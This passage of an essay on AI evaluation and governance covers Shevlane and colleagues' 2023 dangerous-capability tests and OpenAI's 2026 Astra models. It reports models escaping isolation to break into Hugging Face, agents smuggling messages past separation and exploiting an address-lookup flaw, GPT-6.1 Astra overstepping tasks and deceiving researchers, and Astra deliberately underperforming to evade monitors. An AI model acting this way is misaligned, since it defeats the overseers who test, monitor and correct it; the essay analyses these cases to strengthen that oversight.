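OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but published a paper on how it had built the model. It also published research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computation and weights. Several Chinese groups later built similar models. Connor Leahy, the student who had reproduced GPT-2, told Shevlane that almost all of the damage from GPT-3 was done when the paper came out.

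Shevlane accepted in his thesis that OpenAI closely controlled the model but not the ideas behind it. He compared this criticism to the drunk man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. The API is good at preventing direct misuse of one model, but the methods for building the next one may matter more. He still thought the API was a stronger tool than anything laboratories had tried before.

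As with GPT-2, the control lasts only until somebody publishes an equivalent model. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. In July, Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that Chinese open models were beginning to show cyber abilities similar to those of the big American laboratories' models. In June, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That forecast covered competitors in general, and open-weight models could take longer.

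Such a lag lets a developer keep its newest model under control, but it delays the spread of any particular ability only briefly. It also gives defenders such as Anthropic's partners a head start on patching. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the export controls restricted only organizations that badly needed to test their systems. His claim was probably an exaggeration in June, when open models were just starting to catch up, but it becomes more accurate as they get closer.

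## Should test results decide whether a model is trained and released?

A developer that can control access to its models still has to work out which ones need such controls, preferably before it finishes building them. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed that developers test their models to find out. Shevlane's co-authors included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

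They use "extreme risk" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable social and political disruption, such as a war between states. They exclude harm from models that do important jobs badly, which ordinary accuracy tests can often catch. They also exclude harm that comes mostly from wider social and economic forces, because testing a model reveals little about those forces.

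"Model evaluation for extreme risks" calls for two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model could cause serious harm. An alignment evaluation measures whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals nobody gave it. A model that could break into a bank's computers but reliably refused to would have a dangerous capability and might still do well on the alignment evaluation.

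Their list of dangerous capabilities, which they did not consider complete, has nine entries.

| Capability | What a model with it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Find flaws in computer systems, exploit them and avoid detection |
| Deception | Tell believable lies, keep track of what to hide, pass for a person |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, or get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't |
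| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use political influence among many actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Get hold of existing weapons or help build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Carry out plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to obstacles |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or make existing ones better at dangerous tasks |
| Situational awareness | Distinguish training, testing and real use, and behave differently in each |
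| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, earn money, rent computers and run other AI systems |

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) gives high scores in forecasting competitions on world affairs as an example of skill in political strategy. Shevlane's company, Mantic, now builds systems that do well in such competitions. That doesn't make the systems dangerous, since influencing a negotiation requires planning and action as well as a good prediction of the outcome. But under the paper's proposal, a high score would be a reason to test for those other skills.

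The paper's central rule is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it is misaligned. A developer therefore can't dismiss a dangerous ability just because the model seems well behaved. To release such a model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended.

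### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer has 100 hacking tasks and judges that a model able to solve 60 of them could cause extreme harm. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Two small models solve 10 and 25, and the developer predicts from the trend that a planned large model will solve about 40. The developer starts training it and runs the tests at regular intervals. Halfway through, the model solves 50, so the developer pauses training.

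The developer then looks for the cause and finds that some training exercises reward breaking into systems. It can remove those exercises and resume, or train a smaller model if it doesn't trust the fix. It should not just train the model to fail the 100 tasks, which could lower the score while leaving the ability in place. Shevlane and colleagues compare this kind of deliberate cheating to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They also advise developers not to promise customers or investors a release date, so that they are free to pause.

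The finished model solves 55 tasks. Before release, the developer writes a risk assessment covering whether the model is safe to offer and what safeguards it needs. The developer starts with a small group of users and admits more as evidence of safety builds up. It watches for surprises, designs new tests around them, and retests the model after any update that could add risk. If something goes wrong, the developer can restrict or withdraw the model provided it has kept the weights private, which is why this step depends on structured access.

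The early forecast is probably the weakest part of the process. Some abilities appear only in larger models, and a forecast based on small ones would miss them.

The developer's own staff would do much of the testing, because they know the model best and have the most access to it. Shevlane and colleagues suggested putting some of them in a unit separate from the team that builds the model. Outside researchers would look for further problems, and independent auditors would judge whether release was safe. In a mature system, a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or regulator.

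Developers would report alarming results to each other and to regulators, and share their risk assessments before release so that others could criticize them. But the paper doesn't recommend publishing everything, for reasons close to those in Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 paper. Someone could use a set of test questions about weapons to train another model, and a striking result could attract investment in new attacks. Competitors might also rush their own releases after learning how capable a rival's model was. One option is to report alignment problems promptly, but capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold.

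### From the first tests to 2026

In 2023 few such tests existed. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation. Google DeepMind was working on a game called Make-me-say, in which a model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

Google DeepMind's first large set of tests came a year later, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, with Shevlane as the last-named author, tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and a model's ability to reason about itself. Some of the persuasion tests used conversations with human participants, and the cybersecurity tests included hacking puzzles. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities, only early warning signs, and the most developed capabilities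 were persuasion and deception.

Hacking ability has changed the most since then. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed at that level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, it built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

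Part of self-proliferation has also now happened in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. This is evidence that models can break out, but not that they can then support themselves by earning money and renting computers. It also supports the 2023 paper's warning that a badly managed test could cause the harm it was meant to measure.

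### Rules that require a test and rules that require a result

By late 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies set capability thresholds at which a model would need new safeguards, but they differ in how firmly they tie a company's decisions to test results.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties release to results. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, but leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. One critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework says little about how sure OpenAI must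 be that a safeguard works, and so doesn't commit the company to much.

Google DeepMind has a similar arrangement. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, no model can be deployed broadly until an internal body approves a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* credits the April 2026 version with several improvements, but finds that it still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

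Anthropic has loosened the link between test results and its decisions about training and release. Its earlier policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required, and included a commitment to pause development (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organized around a safety roadmap and risk reports, and provides for external review. The company still tests its models, but it now relies more on arguing that the risks are acceptable than on a fixed rule about when to stop.

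The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires developers who sign it to evaluate their most capable models. They may go ahead with development or release only if they judge the risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves.

California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It doesn't set a result that a model must achieve. The state can hold a company to a promise to withhold models that fail a test, but a company that promises less has less to comply with, which gives cautious companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

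### How OpenAI handled two Astra models

In 2026, the two kinds of test led OpenAI to different decisions. It released GPT-6 Astra, which had a dangerous capability, with stronger safeguards, but withheld the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did badly on alignment.

On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra and would slow the model's development, as its framework required. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release. The company attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. Its largest planned run remained on hold until August 28.

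OpenAI released Astra on September 3, after training it to refuse more hacking requests and adding monitoring that could stop unauthorized actions. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also depended on its other safeguards.

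OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was supposed to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

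Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized task and for how it reported its work to users, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). These faults matter more in an agent that acts on someone's computer than in a chatbot, because the user may have only the agent's own report of what it did.

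This is good evidence that an alignment test can stop a release at a leading company, even with a launch planned for the following month. It is weaker evidence that the system would work under strong commercial pressure, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and still had a new flagship to sell. It then released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Jain's statement also included no score or threshold, so outsiders could not tell how far the model had fallen short.

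In November OpenAI set out its wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by staff, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is inadequate.

Internal use by staff needs its own review because it can give a model access to the internet, OpenAI's source code and employees' Slack messages. Shevlane and colleagues raised the possibility of harm from internal use in 2023, giving the example of a coding assistant that inserts subtle flaws into its developer's software. The Hugging Face incident happened at an earlier stage, during testing, so a developer also needs to isolate a model securely before it has any test results to review.

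### How far to trust the tests

The 2023 paper included a frank list of ways in which testing could fail, and recent evidence supports much of it.

Testers can't cover threats they haven't thought of. During the July incident, the models used an internal service for managing software packages to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. OpenAI then built a test based on the incident to see whether a model given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But on September 20 another agent in training found a different way out. It sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, though stopping the work took two and a half hours. The new test was useful, but OpenAI still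 needed monitoring to catch behavior that no test had covered.

Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning could greatly improve its performance. A capability result is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. With old tests, a model may also have seen the answers in training. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

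A model might also hide an ability on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra, when pushed to evade the company's monitors, could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. This shows that OpenAI might not have noticed if Astra had held back on its real safety tests. OpenAI had set up the test to provoke this behavior, so the result doesn't show that Astra did hold back. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which is one of the main things OpenAI monitors.

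A related problem with alignment tests is that a model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model sometimes said it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. A model can therefore score well partly because a test looks artificial.

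Test results are therefore better grounds for stopping a release than for approving one. Some people argue that passing a test proves very little, which is mostly right about a single pass, and Shevlane and colleagues themselves say that testing is necessary but not sufficient. A failure is much more informative. If a model produces a working attack on a browser, it is capable of such an attack, and the faults that tests found in GPT-6.1 Astra were real even if they missed others.

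Test results also apply only to the version tested. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, and the planned update failed within the month. This makes it more worrying that OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, a change that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized in Fortune (2025). The 2023 paper had recommended testing such updates before launch if they could increase risk.

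### Who holds the developer to the result?

Even a reliable test doesn't constrain a company that can choose its own pass mark. The usual reply is that developers know their models best and that outsiders can check their work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This should make it harder to hide a bad result, but it falls well short of the approval by an auditor or regulator that the 2023 paper described. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires such approval before release.

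Competition is a harder problem because it can weaken the rules themselves. When Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" on releasing models, although he welcomed its honesty. The person who led the change argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy had never been as binding as it looked, because Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

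That defends Anthropic fairly well against the charge of breaking its word, but it supports the more general criticism. If a company will stop only when its rivals do, its test results alone can't decide whether it stops. OpenAI has since argued for stronger requirements. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If governments required this of every leading developer, a company that paused after a bad result would have less reason to fear that its rivals would ignore their own bad results.
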